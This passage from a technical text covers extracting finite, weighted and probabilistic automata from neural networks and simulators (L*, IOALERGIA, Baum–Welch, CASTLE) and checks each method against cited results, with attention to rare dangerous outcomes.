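Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognize balanced parentheses, a language whose automaton would need infinitely many states. The training sequences were made up of letters from the 26-letter alphabet and the two parentheses, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. The GRU reached 100% accuracy on its 44,697 training sequences, and the LSTM did the same on its 44,816.

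A DFA that handles nesting up to depth d needs d + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to d and one for sequences that are already wrong. Thirteen states would therefore cover everything in the training data. L* reached that size as the white-box search supplied counterexamples. After "))", the search returned "(())", then "((()))", then "(((())))", and so on. Each took a few seconds to find and raised the depth that the hypothesis could handle by one.

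Through the first eight of the ten counterexamples for the GRU, the run looked exactly like an extraction from a network that counts perfectly. The ninth broke this pattern because it was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. The next hypothesis resembled an automaton for balanced parentheses but was no longer correct at any depth limit.

Random sampling didn't reach deep enough nesting to find such a mistake. The chance that six random symbols form ((())) is about one in 480 million, although longer sequences with letters in between can also reach that depth. In 400 seconds, random sampling reached depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM, and the automata agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training sequences. The white-box search reached depth 8 for both, with 99.98% agreement. That agreement is probably so high because few training sequences nest more deeply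 than 8, so it's little evidence of agreement on deeper nesting.

### Telling the cases apart

When a hypothesis keeps growing, the network may be a large finite machine, it may use a counter or a stack, or it may have generalised badly. No finite number of queries can settle this with certainty, because some finite machine fits any finite set of answers. But the way the hypothesis grows is informative. One can count how many different rows the observation table has for histories of up to L inputs, given enough suffixes to separate them:

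| Behaviour | Different rows for histories up to length L |
|---|---|
| Finite machine with n states | Rises to n and stays there |
| Balanced brackets of one kind (a counter) | L + 2 |
| Balanced brackets of two kinds (a stack) | 2^(L+1) |
| Bad generalisation | Often irregular, with sudden jumps |

A finite-state machine can look like a stack when L is small. For example, if a machine remembers its last ten binary inputs, the number of rows doubles each time L increases by one, until L reaches 10. It therefore makes sense to keep increasing L well past the point where a pattern first appears.

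If the counterexamples suggest counting, a direct test takes much less computation than more rounds of L*. The test runs the network on n opening brackets followed by n − 1, n or n + 1 closing brackets, with n far beyond the training depth. Even n = 1,000 takes only about 2,000 steps per run. Correct answers throughout suggest a counter. If the network correctly accepts nesting up to some depth and rejects everything deeper, it behaves like a finite machine. Scattered errors suggest bad generalisation. These patterns can also occur together, as in the GRU that handled eight levels correctly before its mistake was found.

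For a task with a known specification, one should also check whether the network's output on each counterexample is correct. If many outputs are wrong, the likely cause is bad generalisation, as with the network for the third Tomita language, whose hypotheses grew from five states to hundreds. For a simulator without a specification, it helps to repeat the extraction with different random tests. Complete extractions must all return the same automaton, because the smallest automaton for a language is unique, whereas incomplete extractions from an irregular network will usually differ.

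Comparing hidden vectors can sometimes prove that a finite-state machine reproduces a network exactly. The extraction method in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats every distinct hidden vector as a state. If two histories lead to exactly the same vector, all their continuations produce the same outputs. If following every input from every known vector leads to no new ones, the resulting automaton is exact without an equivalence query. The vectors must match to the last digit, so the method is worth trying mainly on small or heavily rounded networks.

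### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to set a limit on time, rounds or states and return the last hypothesis. Without limits, some extractions by Weiss and colleagues produced automata with more than 30,000 states. Mayr and Yovine's 2018 bounded version of L* also limits query length.

Hypotheses from interrupted runs vary a lot in quality. The automaton with 118 states agreed with its network on at least 99.9% of the sampled sequences of each length, and the one with 441 states agreed on all of them, but the 134-state automaton for email addresses did barely better than chance. The last hypothesis isn't always the best, so it is sensible to test each hypothesis on the same random sample and keep the one with the fewest disagreements. Estimating the chosen hypothesis's error rate still requires a fresh sample.

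It is often better to limit the inputs. If a simulator only runs for 200 steps at a time, the learner can ignore any counterexample beyond step 200. One can also limit the nesting depth, and a limit of 11 gives 13 states however long the sequences are. The automaton then does not describe the network on inputs outside the limit, so a model checker has to apply the same limit. Otherwise, it may report violations that the network cannot produce in use, or certify behaviour that nobody tested.

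### Weighted automata

A network whose output is a number may match a small weighted automaton even if no DFA is small enough. A weighted automaton keeps a vector of numbers instead of a single current state. Each input symbol σ multiplies this vector by a matrix A_σ, so the weight of a sequence is

f(σ₁ … σₙ) = αᵀ · A_σ₁ · … · A_σₙ · β,

where α is the initial vector and β turns the final vector into a number. Two "states" are enough to compute the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. The vector is (1, c), and each bracket adds 1 to c or subtracts 1 from it.

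The corresponding observation table, which contains the network's output f(uv) for every prefix u and suffix v, is called a Hankel matrix. A weighted automaton for f exists exactly if this infinite matrix has finite rank, and the rank is the smallest possible number of states. If a network only accepts or rejects and no DFA reproduces it, then no weighted automaton does either. This is because, if the matrix has rank r, the entries in r suitable columns determine the whole row. With entries of only 0 and 1, there are at most 2^r different rows, so a DFA exists as well.

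*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) extends L* to this setting. A row needs no new state if it is approximately a combination of existing rows. To search for counterexamples, the program fits a function from the network's hidden vectors to the automaton's vectors and uses it to prioritise sequences from regions it has rarely visited. The search may never end, so the program also accepts the hypothesis once it reaches a sequence longer than 20 symbols, the maximum length in training.

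They first tested the method on networks trained to imitate random weighted automata. With one setting, the mean squared error was 0.00044 for outputs between 0 and 1, or a typical error of about 0.02. Extraction took nearly two hours on average. A plain breadth-first search was slightly more accurate in about the same time, but the new method did better on networks whose training data excluded some patterns. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks.

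Okudono and colleagues also trained a network to output 1 − (½)^N for balanced parentheses nested N deep and 0 for unbalanced ones. No weighted automaton computes this function. Like the DFAs, the extracted automata handled nesting only to a limited depth, which was 1, or 2 with a more thorough search.

In Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2025), *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, the learner calculates the automaton directly from a finite block H of the Hankel matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, factors the block as H = PS, where the number of columns of P is the rank. With H_σ for the block of outputs f(uσv), the transition matrices are

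A_σ = P⁺ H_σ S⁺,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that are not square. Counterexamples add new prefixes and suffixes, and a partition of the hidden vectors helps to find them. With 200 prefixes, 200 suffixes and ten symbols, the blocks have 440,000 entries, though many repeat the same sequence. When they published the method, Wickramasinghe and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested it.

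Weighted automata are harder to verify than DFAs. Even a weighted automaton with two states can reach infinitely many vectors, so a model checker cannot visit them all. In general, it is undecidable whether some sequence has a weight above a given threshold.

### Learning grammars instead

Nesting requires a model with a stack. da Silva and Yovine learn visibly pushdown grammars, in which each symbol determines whether the stack grows, shrinks or stays the same. The user must specify which symbols open and close a level. The program then turns each well-matched sequence into a tree. An opening bracket becomes a node with two branches, one for the contents of the pair and one for the matching closing bracket and the rest. Starting at the leaves, a tree automaton computes each node's state from the states of its branches. The tree already connects matching brackets, so the automaton doesn't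 need to count, and two states are enough for balanced brackets of any depth.

The learner is a version of L* for trees that replaces equivalence queries with random trees, using the same PAC formula as for sequences. In the original method, it rejects every tree that doesn't represent a well-matched sequence, without running the network. This saves queries but hides the kind of mistake that Weiss and colleagues found in the GRU. Da Silva and Yovine therefore added a variant that also runs the network on badly matched sequences. Each badly matched sequence that the network accepts is a "witness" that no visibly pushdown grammar with these brackets describes the network.

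They tried both variants on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets of one kind:

| | Original method | With badly matched sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| States of the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |
| Badly matched sequences tried | 78 | 12,001 |
| Of these, accepted by the network | 33 | 9,535 |

The original method returned the intended grammar, although the network accepted 79% of the badly matched sequences tried in the longer run. The learner chose those sequences, so 79% isn't an error rate for random inputs. The correct grammar is almost no evidence that the network learned the task. With only one kind of bracket and no other symbols, every well-matched sequence belongs to the language, so a network that accepts everything would have produced the same grammar. As a check, da Silva and Yovine ran the longer variant on 15 languages that do have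 such a grammar. It tried 24,228 badly matched sequences and found no witnesses.

The variant that includes badly matched sequences is certain to finish only if some tree automaton describes all the network's answers, so it can still grow without end on an irregular network. Testing at least some badly matched sequences is still worthwhile for networks that process nested inputs. In the shorter run, 78 extra queries were enough to rule out the grammar as a complete description of the transformer.

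## Learning a Markov decision process by merging states

When a simulator draws its next observation at random, the learner has to estimate probabilities from many runs. ALERGIA, which Rafael Carrasco and Jose Oncina published in 1994, estimates them without queries. It arranges recorded sequences in a tree and merges nodes whose continuations are similar.

ALERGIA learns systems that produce outputs but receive no inputs. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) adapts it to traces in which actions and observations alternate. The adapted algorithm, IOALERGIA, compares how often each output follows a given action but ignores how often each action occurs, since that depends on whoever chose the actions. It produces a deterministic labelled MDP.

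### The red-blue framework

IOALERGIA works in six steps:

1. Build a prefix tree from the traces. Traces with the same beginning share nodes. Each node carries the observation that ended its history as a label, and each edge carries the number of traces that took it.
2. Colour the root red and its children blue. Red nodes are states of the final model. Blue nodes are the children of red nodes that still await a decision.
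3. Take the first blue node in some fixed order and test it against the red nodes. Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label, if each action leads to similar output frequencies, and if the same holds for all pairs of corresponding successors, down to the ends of the traces.
4. If a red node is compatible, merge the blue node into it. The edge that led to the blue node now leads to the red one, and the counts below the blue node join the corresponding counts below the red one.
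5. If no red node is compatible, colour the blue node red. It is a new state.
6. When no blue nodes remain, divide each count by the total for its state and action. This turns the counts into probabilities.

Merging adds counts but never deletes any, so the final model can still produce every recorded trace. RPNI, a 1992 algorithm for deterministic systems, follows the same steps but uses a stricter test: a single contradictory output prevents two nodes from being merged. It is usually the better choice for a network with deterministic outputs.

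### The compatibility test

Suppose that a certain output followed an action f₁ out of n₁ times at one node and f₂ out of n₂ times at another. The test treats the two underlying probabilities as equal if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/a)),

where the user chooses a. If n₁ or n₂ is zero, the nodes pass.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which a frequency f/n differs from the true probability by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to a and solving for t gives a margin of √(½ ln(2/a))/√n. If both nodes have the same true probability, both frequencies lie within their margins with probability at least (1 − a)², and then they differ by less than the sum of the margins. The formula therefore uses a to limit the risk of separating two nodes that are the same, but it does not limit the risk of merging two that are different.

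With a = 0.05, the last factor is about 1.358. For two nodes with seven visits each, the threshold is 1.03, but two frequencies can differ by at most 1. The frequency test therefore needs at least eight visits to each node before it can separate them, even if one always leads to a crash and the other never does. Nodes deep in the tree often have fewer. If 10,000 traces consist of random choices between two actions, only about ten of them follow any particular sequence of ten actions.

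Merging doesn't increase these numbers, because IOALERGIA keeps an unmerged copy of the tree and runs all tests on it. Pooling the counts of merged states would make them larger, but the counts would then depend on the outcomes of earlier tests, and Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples.

### A run on 30 traces

Consider a heater simulator that should output an alarm on the second and every later consecutive h, but misses one alarm in ten. Suppose there are 30 traces. Twenty have the inputs h, h, and the second h triggers an alarm in 18 of them. The other ten have the inputs o, h. All remaining outputs, and the label at the start, are ok. The prefix tree has six nodes:

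| Node | History | Label | Outputs after h | Outputs after o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | ok | ok 20 | ok 10 |
| A | h | ok | alarm 18, ok 2 | none recorded |
| B | o | ok | ok 10 | none recorded |
| C | h, h with an alarm | alarm | none recorded | none recorded |
| D | h, h without an alarm | ok | none recorded | none recorded |
| E | o, h | ok | none recorded | none recorded |

With a = 0.05, the algorithm first compares A with the root. After h, the frequency of an alarm is 0 at the root and 0.9 at A. This difference exceeds the threshold of 0.607, so A becomes red. B passes the test against the root because both always output ok after h, and their successors E and A pass because E has no continuation. The algorithm therefore merges B with the root, and o now correctly leads from the root back to the root. C becomes red because no red node has the label "alarm".

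The last remaining state, D, has no continuation either, so there is no evidence against merging it with the root, and the algorithm merges them. The final model has three states, like the simulator, and the correct alarm probability of 18/20 at A. But after a missed alarm, the model returns to the root, where the next h never triggers an alarm, whereas in the simulator it triggers one 90% of the time. At least four traces would have to continue from D with another h for the algorithm to keep D separate from the root, even if all of them then triggered an alarm.

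### Rare dangerous outcomes

The same thing happens when there is some evidence but too little. Suppose an action led to a crash in 40 of 400 visits to one node (10%) and in 20 of 100 visits to another (20%). The frequencies differ by 0.1, and the threshold is (0.05 + 0.1) · 1.358 ≈ 0.204. The algorithm merges the nodes unless something else separates them, and the merged state has a crash probability of 12%. With a hundred times as much data, the threshold falls to about 0.020 and the algorithm keeps the nodes separate.

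The test can miss even a large difference. If there were no crashes in the 400 visits to one node and 20 in the 100 visits to the other, the difference would be 0.2, just under the threshold. The merged state would then have a crash probability of 4%, although crashes would have occurred in 20% of the visits to the second node. If both nodes had the same crash probability, the chance that all 20 crashes would fall within those 100 visits would be less than one in a trillion. The test misses the difference because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for every probability, even though observed frequencies fluctuate much less when the probability is near 0 than when it is near ½.

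To distinguish a state that never crashes from one that crashes with probability p, the test needs about 7.4/p² visits to each. For p = 1%, this is about 74,000 visits, whereas 300 visits to the crashing state are enough to see at least one crash with 95% probability. Between 300 and 74,000 visits, the traces are likely to contain crashes, but the model can assign them to the wrong situations. An analyst should therefore look up the recorded crashes directly instead of relying on the model's crash probabilities.

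A chi-squared test takes the smaller fluctuations into account and would separate even the 10% and 20% nodes at the 5% level. Muškardin tried it in an active learner, found its results more variable than those of the Hoeffding test, and slightly preferred the Hoeffding test. The chi-squared approximation is also least reliable when an output, such as a rare crash, has occurred only a few times.

### Choosing the significance level

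A smaller a widens the threshold and gives a smaller model. The effect is weak because a enters the formula only through the square root of a logarithm. Lowering a from 0.05 to 0.005 widens the threshold by 27%. To separate the 10% and 20% nodes without more data, a would have to be above 0.82, which would leave almost no guarantee against splitting identical states.

Mao and colleagues run the algorithm with different values of a and keep the model with the highest Bayesian information criterion,

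BIC = ln P(S) − ½ · |Q| · |I| · |O| · ln N,

where P(S) is the probability of the data under the model, N is the number of recorded symbols, and |Q|, |I| and |O| are the numbers of states, inputs and outputs. The second term penalises each additional state. With two inputs, two outputs and 10,000 symbols, a state costs 18.4 points. Keeping the 10% and 20% nodes apart would gain only 3.4 points, so the criterion favours merging them too. For the nodes with no crashes in 400 visits and 20 in 100, the gain is 33.9 points, and any a above 0.057 separates them. Trying several values is therefore worthwhile. Often many of them lead to the same model. For one simulated slot machine, Mao and colleagues got the best model with every a from about 0.002 to 0.155.

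### Convergence in the limit

According to Mao and colleagues, IOALERGIA finds the correct model in the limit, on these assumptions:

- The system behaves exactly like some finite deterministic labelled MDP.
- Whoever chooses the actions keeps trying every one of them. Traces from a trained agent usually violate this, because the agent avoids most actions.
- The traces are independent runs from the same start. Their lengths have no upper limit and don't depend on what happens during the run.

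With probability one, the learned structure is then eventually correct, up to equivalent states, and the transition probabilities converge to the true ones. The same holds for the results of model checking. Let φ be a property in linear temporal logic, which describes single runs, such as "a crash eventually occurs". Let Pᵐᵃˣ(φ) be the highest probability of φ that any way of choosing actions can achieve. If Aₙ is the model learned from n traces and M is the true one, then

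P( limₙ Pᵐᵃˣ(φ in Aₙ) = Pᵐᵃˣ(φ in M) ) = 1,

and the lowest probability converges in the same way. The result doesn't extend to PCTL, a logic whose formulas can contain probability thresholds. An example is "the system reaches a state with a crash probability of at least 0.1". If the true probability in some state is exactly 0.1, its estimates can keep falling on both sides of the threshold, so the answer never settles.

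The proof also requires a to shrink as the data grow. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, prove a similar theorem for an active learner with a = 1/nʳ and r > 2. The number of tests grows at most in proportion to n, and once there are enough data, each test is wrong with probability at most about 2a. The error probabilities for all sample sizes therefore have a finite sum, which implies that errors occur at only finitely many sample sizes. But with r = 3 and 10,000 traces, a is 10⁻¹², and separating two nodes takes almost eight times as many visits as with a = 0.05. Tappler and colleagues got better results in practice with a fixed at 0.05, which the theorem doesn't cover.

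The theorem does not bound the error for a finite sample. The structure stays correct after some number of traces, but the user cannot tell whether a given data set has reached that number.

The first assumption is also doubtful for a neural simulator, especially after a mapper has sorted its outputs into bins. Mao and colleagues tested what happens when it fails, using a slot machine with three reels. The middle reel had two kinds of bar that looked identical but changed the odds on the other reels. The learned model still gave good estimates of the highest and lowest probability of winning each prize. But when the first two reels show bars and the player spins the third, the chance of a third bar is 5% with one kind of middle bar and 30% with the other, so the true maximum is 0.30. The learned models gave values between 0.03 and 0.07. Because the two kinds look identical, the models return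 something like an average, and the less favourable kind is nine times as common if the first reel already shows a bar. If the third bar were a crash, a model checker would report a worst-case probability at least four times too low.

### Adding rules to the merging

The red-blue framework can also use other compatibility tests. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025) added a general version of the framework to AALpy, an open-source Python library for automata learning, and described it in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*. The user supplies a function that decides whether two nodes are compatible and, optionally, one that scores possible merges. Implementing IOALERGIA this way takes about twenty lines of code.

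Their example is a car alarm that sometimes fails to register a closing door when the car is locked but open. They recorded 200 traces of 10 to 20 random inputs and learned several models with a = 0.05. Plain IOALERGIA merged too much and returned a model with one state too few. A second version chose the merge with the most supporting evidence and tested the pooled counts. Its only mistake was to merge the faulty armed state with the corresponding state of a working alarm. The model still contained the fault but gave less information about how to reproduce it.

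Von Berg and Aichernig also tried a rule based on knowledge of the car. Each lock input switches between locked and unlocked, and each door input between open and closed. Two histories therefore cannot lead to the same state if one has an odd number of lock inputs and the other an even number, and the same holds for door inputs. This rule produced the same single mistake. Another version treated rare outputs as recording errors and returned the correct model of an alarm without the fault. That is useful for noisy recordings, but in a safety analysis it would remove the behaviour the analyst is looking for.

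For safety, it would make more sense to add a rule in the opposite direction. The rule could forbid merging a node that has led to a crash with a frequently visited node that never has. This would separate the node with 20 crashes in 100 visits from the node with 400 visits and no crashes. The model would be larger, since some states with the same small crash probability will look different by chance.

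### Choosing which runs to sample

A learner that can query the simulator can seek out informative traces instead of waiting for them. Tappler and colleagues extended L* to deterministic labelled MDPs. The rows of their observation table are histories of actions and outputs, and each cell holds counts of the outputs seen over repeated runs. Two rows match if they end in the same output and no pair of cells fails the Hoeffding test. Once both cells in a pair have enough samples, the learner also separates the rows if some output has occurred in one cell and never in the other, much like the rule for crashes above.

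Matching in this sense isn't transitive. With 400 visits each, the test treats crash rates of 10% and 20% as equal, and also 20% and 30%, but not 10% and 30%. The learner therefore takes the history it has observed most often as a representative, groups all matching histories with it, and repeats this with the remaining histories. In IOALERGIA, the result in such cases depends on the order of the tests.

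Between hypotheses, the learner collects more runs for rarely observed cells and searches for counterexamples. Learning ends when nearly all rows match exactly one representative. The learner does not stop just because it finds no counterexamples, since more data can still improve the probabilities.

Muškardin's version stops when this share levels off and directs more runs to histories that match several representatives. It also learns stochastic Mealy machines, which assign a joint probability to the next state and the output and are often smaller than MDPs. The faulty coffee machine needs two states instead of three, and a simulated robot on a grid needs 42 instead of 72. Muškardin compared it with the original L* for MDPs and with IOALERGIA on six simulated systems. IOALERGIA received as many random traces as the original L* had used. The errors are the average absolute differences between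 probabilities computed on the learned and the true model:

| System | Traces, L* for stochastic Mealy machines | Error | Traces, original L* for MDPs | Error | Error, IOALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35-state grid | 44,954 | 0.017 | 391,530 | 0.011 | 0.667 |
| 72-state grid | 113,690 | 0.04 | 515,950 | 0.069 | 0.163 |
| MQTT | 39,904 | 0.015 | 300,500 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| TCP | 54,514 | 0.005 | 279,423 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
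| Bluetooth | 35,605 | 0.011 | 317,446 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Slot machine | 622,285 | 0.011 | 1,567,487 | 0.015 | 0.35 |

Two rows of the table don't fit results elsewhere in the thesis. For the 72-state grid, those results show an IOALERGIA error of 0.657 with 250,000 random traces, and the detailed results for stochastic Mealy machines average about 0.006. For the slot machine, they show an IOALERGIA error of only 0.04. The advantage of active learning is therefore probably larger on the grid and smaller on the slot machine than the table suggests.

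The grid is hard for IOALERGIA because the robot observes only the type of terrain, which many tiles share. In the experiment by Tappler and colleagues, IOALERGIA found 31 of the 72 states from 457,927 traces. Once tiles with the same terrain have merged, the model no longer records where the robot is, and no plan leads reliably to the goal. In the learned model, the probability of reaching the goal within 14 steps was at most 0.02, while the true maximum is 0.93. L* found all 72 states, and the maximum in its model was 0.94. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, used IOALERGIA to recover all 437 states of a slot machine from only 23,246 traces. The slot machine's labels showed all three reels and the number of spins, so the states could be told apart mostly by their labels.

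Active learning can miss rare outcomes too. Tappler and colleagues learned a model of a protocol in which two processes toss coins until they agree. For some orders of steps, the probability that the first process ends on heads and the second on tails can reach 0.107. Both L* and IOALERGIA returned models that gave this outcome zero probability. L* found 163 of the 272 states and IOALERGIA found 94, and the outcome occurred too rarely, if at all, in the samples for either method. The calculations took 53 minutes for L* and under four seconds for IOALERGIA. If only one property matters, it may be better to direct the sampling towards it, as probabilistic black-box checking does.

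Much of the work in active learning is reaching the same history again and again. If each of eight steps has two equally likely outputs, a particular sequence of outputs occurs on average once in 256 runs. Restarting a neural simulator from saved hidden vectors avoids most of this work. If a mapper has binned the outputs, the program should save several vectors for each history, because one bin can contain situations with different futures.

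### Fixing the number of states in advance

The Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for models with hidden states, doesn't need the assumption that each trace leads to exactly one state. Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)*, adapted it to MDPs. The user fixes the number of states and supplies an initial model, which can be random. The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It first computes how likely the system was to be in each state at each point of every trace, given the current model. It then sets the probability of moving from s to s′ with output ℓ after action a to

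expected number of such moves / expected number of times a occurred in s.

The probability of the data never decreases from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops when this probability hardly increases. It may end at a model that no small change improves, even though a much better model exists.

In principle, such a model could represent the two hidden kinds of bar on the slot machine. Baum–Welch also makes good use of small samples. On a small grid, a nine-state Baum–Welch model learned from 1,000 traces of ten steps gave held-out traces almost as high a probability as the true model did. IOALERGIA's model had ten states and gave some of these traces a probability of zero. However, IOALERGIA ran orders of magnitude faster, and Baum–Welch tends to overfit when the model has too many states.

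Bacci and colleagues then let the Baum–Welch algorithm choose its own runs, favouring actions it had rarely tried in the states the system was probably in. On the 35-state grid, it used 1,200 traces and a 19-state model, and its three model-checking results were within 0.19 of the true values. IOALERGIA's results were off by 0.49 to 0.73 with 387,746 traces, and L*'s were within 0.02 with 391,530 traces. Baum–Welch may be more useful for a slow simulator because it needed far fewer traces.

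In Baum–Welch, a transition with probability zero stays at zero in every later round. This matters for safety because an initial model built from traces without a crash may rule out crashes permanently, however many occur in later runs. Starting every transition with a small positive probability avoids this.

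## Models learned from the trajectories of deep reinforcement learning agents

State merging works best when observations repeat and the traces contain every action. Traces of a trained agent in a continuous environment usually meet neither condition, because the observations are vectors of real numbers that almost never repeat and the agent avoids many actions.

CASTLE, the method from *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, addresses the first problem but only part of the second. It learns a model of the environment from an agent's recorded episodes. In the published experiments, the environments were ordinary physics simulations, and only the agents were neural networks. But CASTLE needs only recorded trajectories and the ability to generate new ones, so it could be applied to a neural simulator in the same way.

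### From real numbers to labels

CASTLE first reduces the number of dimensions in the state vectors. If the shorter vectors predict the agent's next action as well as the original ones, the reduction has probably kept what matters for the task. The automatic version uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate states in which the agent acted differently. In the semi-manual version, a person designs features, such as arithmetic combinations of the original numbers, and trains small decision trees to predict the action from them. This took Muškardin a few hours. Judging the reduction by how well it predicts actions is risky for a safety analysis, because two situations may look the same after the reduction if the agent acts alike in both, even if one is far more dangerous.

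The program then rescales the vectors and groups them with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k cluster centres. The cluster's number becomes the observation. The first state of every episode also gets the label "init", and the last gets "goal" or "bad".

In the Mountain Car task, for example, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill within 200 steps. Its state is its position and velocity, and the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. A trace might begin with init, left, cluster 1, right, cluster 1, and end in cluster 15 with the label "goal".

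IOALERGIA learns an MDP from these traces. It can split one cluster into several states if the behavior that follows them differs. With 16 clusters, the Mountain Car models usually had 28 to 52 states. That is too few to track a 200-step time limit, so the models represent the limit as a small chance of failure instead of a deadline.

CASTLE's final models had only 1.1 to 1.9 states per cluster, and some of the extra states exist just to carry the labels "goal" and "bad". With the significance level a set to 0.005, two nodes need at least 12 visits each before their output frequencies can separate them. If every step had just two equally likely outcomes, only the first seven levels of a tree built from 2,500 episodes would have that many visits per node, but the episodes in the experiments lasted 84 to 224 steps on average. Most of the model's structure therefore has to come from the clusters.

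### Planning, sampling and relearning

Once CASTLE has a model, a probabilistic model checker computes the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal after taking each action in each state. In each state, the policy picks the action with the highest such probability. CASTLE then runs this policy in the real environment to collect new episodes.

To do so, it has to know which model state the environment is in. This is often unclear, because the environment may enter a cluster that the model doesn't list as a successor of the current state. CASTLE therefore keeps a belief B, a probability distribution over at most four model states, and updates it at every step:

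1. Each state in the belief votes for its preferred action, with a weight equal to its probability. CASTLE draws the action at random according to these weights.
2. The environment takes the step. CASTLE measures the distance from the new vector to every cluster centre and fits a normal distribution to these distances.
3. For every model state s′ that the action can reach from a state s in the belief, it adds B(s) · (1 − F(d)) to the weight of s′. Here d is the distance to the centre of the cluster of s′, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted normal distribution.
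4. It keeps the four states with the largest weights and rescales them so that they add up to one.

Suppose the belief is 0.7 for state p and 0.3 for state q, and the chosen action leads from p to p′ and from q to q′. The new vector's distance to the centre for p′ is two standard deviations below average, and its distance to the centre for q′ is one standard deviation above average. The weights are 0.7 · 0.977 ≈ 0.684 and 0.3 · 0.159 ≈ 0.048, so the new belief is about 93% for p′ and 7% for q′. If the preferred action is "left" in p′ and "right" in q′, CASTLE goes left 93% of the time.

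This update uses the model only to decide which successors are possible and ignores their probabilities. Errors in the transition probabilities therefore don't affect the tracking, as long as the model contains the correct successor.

After 50 episodes, CASTLE adds the new traces to the old ones and learns a new model with the same clusters. In most of the experiments it did this 25 times.

### Four control tasks

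The researchers tried CASTLE on four standard tasks. Apart from Mountain Car, these were Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum with two links), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft between two flags) and Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart). For each task, a pretrained agent supplied 2,500 demonstration episodes, or 210,000 to 560,000 steps. No state occurred twice, so without clustering the models would have had as many states as there were steps. The results are averages over five runs:

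| Task | Reduction | Clusters | States in the model | Reward of the best policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | hand-made | 256 | 472 | −113 ± 41 | 42% |
| Acrobot | LDA | 256 | 482 | −156 ± 63 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | hand-made | 1,024 | 1,122 | 213 ± 80 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | LDA | 1,024 | 1,100 | 103 ± 138 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | none | 256 | 363 | −136 ± 28 | 42% |
| Cartpole | none | 128 | 213 | 195 ± 18 | 88% |

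The cluster counts come from Muškardin's thesis. The 2023 version of the paper lists 512 clusters for Lunar Lander.

Cartpole counts as solved at a reward of 195, so a model with 213 states was enough for this task. In Lunar Lander, the policy with hand-made features earned more reward than two of the three deep reinforcement learning agents it was compared with. The policies with either reduction avoided crashes, and when they failed to land, they hovered near the landing site. This is probably because the policy maximises the chance of landing eventually, and landing sooner brings little benefit under a model that cannot track the number of steps.

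The automatic reduction did much worse than the hand-made features. Standard LDA always produces fewer dimensions than there are actions. It therefore reduces Lunar Lander's eight dimensions to at most three and Acrobot's six to at most two, which may be too few.

The success rates don't all measure the same thing. For Acrobot, success means reaching the target height within 100 steps. If the limit is raised to 130 steps, the rates rise to 82% and 35%. The 42% for Mountain Car probably refers to a stricter target than reaching the top within 200 steps. If 58% of the episodes had used all 200 steps, the others would have had to finish in about 48 steps on average to bring the overall average to 136, but the agent that supplied the demonstrations needed 110.

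CASTLE used about 490,000 steps for Mountain Car, compared with a million to train the deep reinforcement learning agent. But CASTLE first needed demonstrations from the trained agent, so it didn't really save steps.

### Why a good policy is weak evidence about probabilities

These results show that the models are good enough for planning, which only requires a model to rank the best action first in the situations that the policy reaches. Suppose one action succeeds 95% of the time and another 60%, but the model's estimates are 70% and 50%. Planning with the model still selects the first action, but an analyst who uses the model to estimate that action's failure probability gets 30% instead of 5%.

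A direct test would compare the model's predicted success probability with the success rate in fresh episodes. Muškardin reports rewards and success rates but not this comparison. Even a close match would validate only one prediction for one policy, and errors in different parts of the model could cancel out.

CASTLE collects new episodes by following its own policy, so they mainly correct errors that affect that policy. In situations the policy does not reach, the model still depends on what the demonstrations contain.

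### Actions the agent avoids

Suppose that an agent controlling a lander nearly always keeps the engine on until touchdown, and cuts it just above the ground only five times in 2,500 episodes. Suppose also that cutting the engine there leads to a crash 30% of the time.

The probability that none of the five attempts ends in a crash is 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%, and the model then contains no crash after this action. Zero crashes in five attempts would still be compatible with a crash risk of up to 45%, the 95% upper confidence limit. If one attempt ends in a crash, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. The sample size for this action is only five, although the data set contains 2,500 episodes.

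Merging can make the estimate worse. The cluster might also contain landers already standing on the ground, where the agent has cut the engine 2,500 times without harm. Even if four of the five early attempts ended in a crash, the difference of 0.8 in crash frequency would be just below the threshold of 0.81, so the algorithm would merge the two nodes unless something else separated them. The crash probability in the merged state would then be 4 in 2,505, or 0.16%. The five attempts would probably also lie on five different branches of the tree, which would make them even easier to merge.

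Fine-tuning corrects some of these errors. If the model gives early engine cut-off a 100% chance of success and the usual action 95%, CASTLE's policy cuts the engine early. About 15 of the next 50 episodes then end in a crash, and the estimated risk rises from 0 in 5 to 15 in 55, or 27%. However, the model can continue to underestimate a good action. If the action failed the only time the agent tried it, CASTLE would try it again only by chance, when the belief includes another state for which the policy favors that action.

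A model learned from recorded trajectories has no transitions for actions missing from those trajectories. If a model checker uses it to compute the highest crash probability under any controller, the result covers only controllers that stick to recorded actions, so an unsafe environment can look safe.

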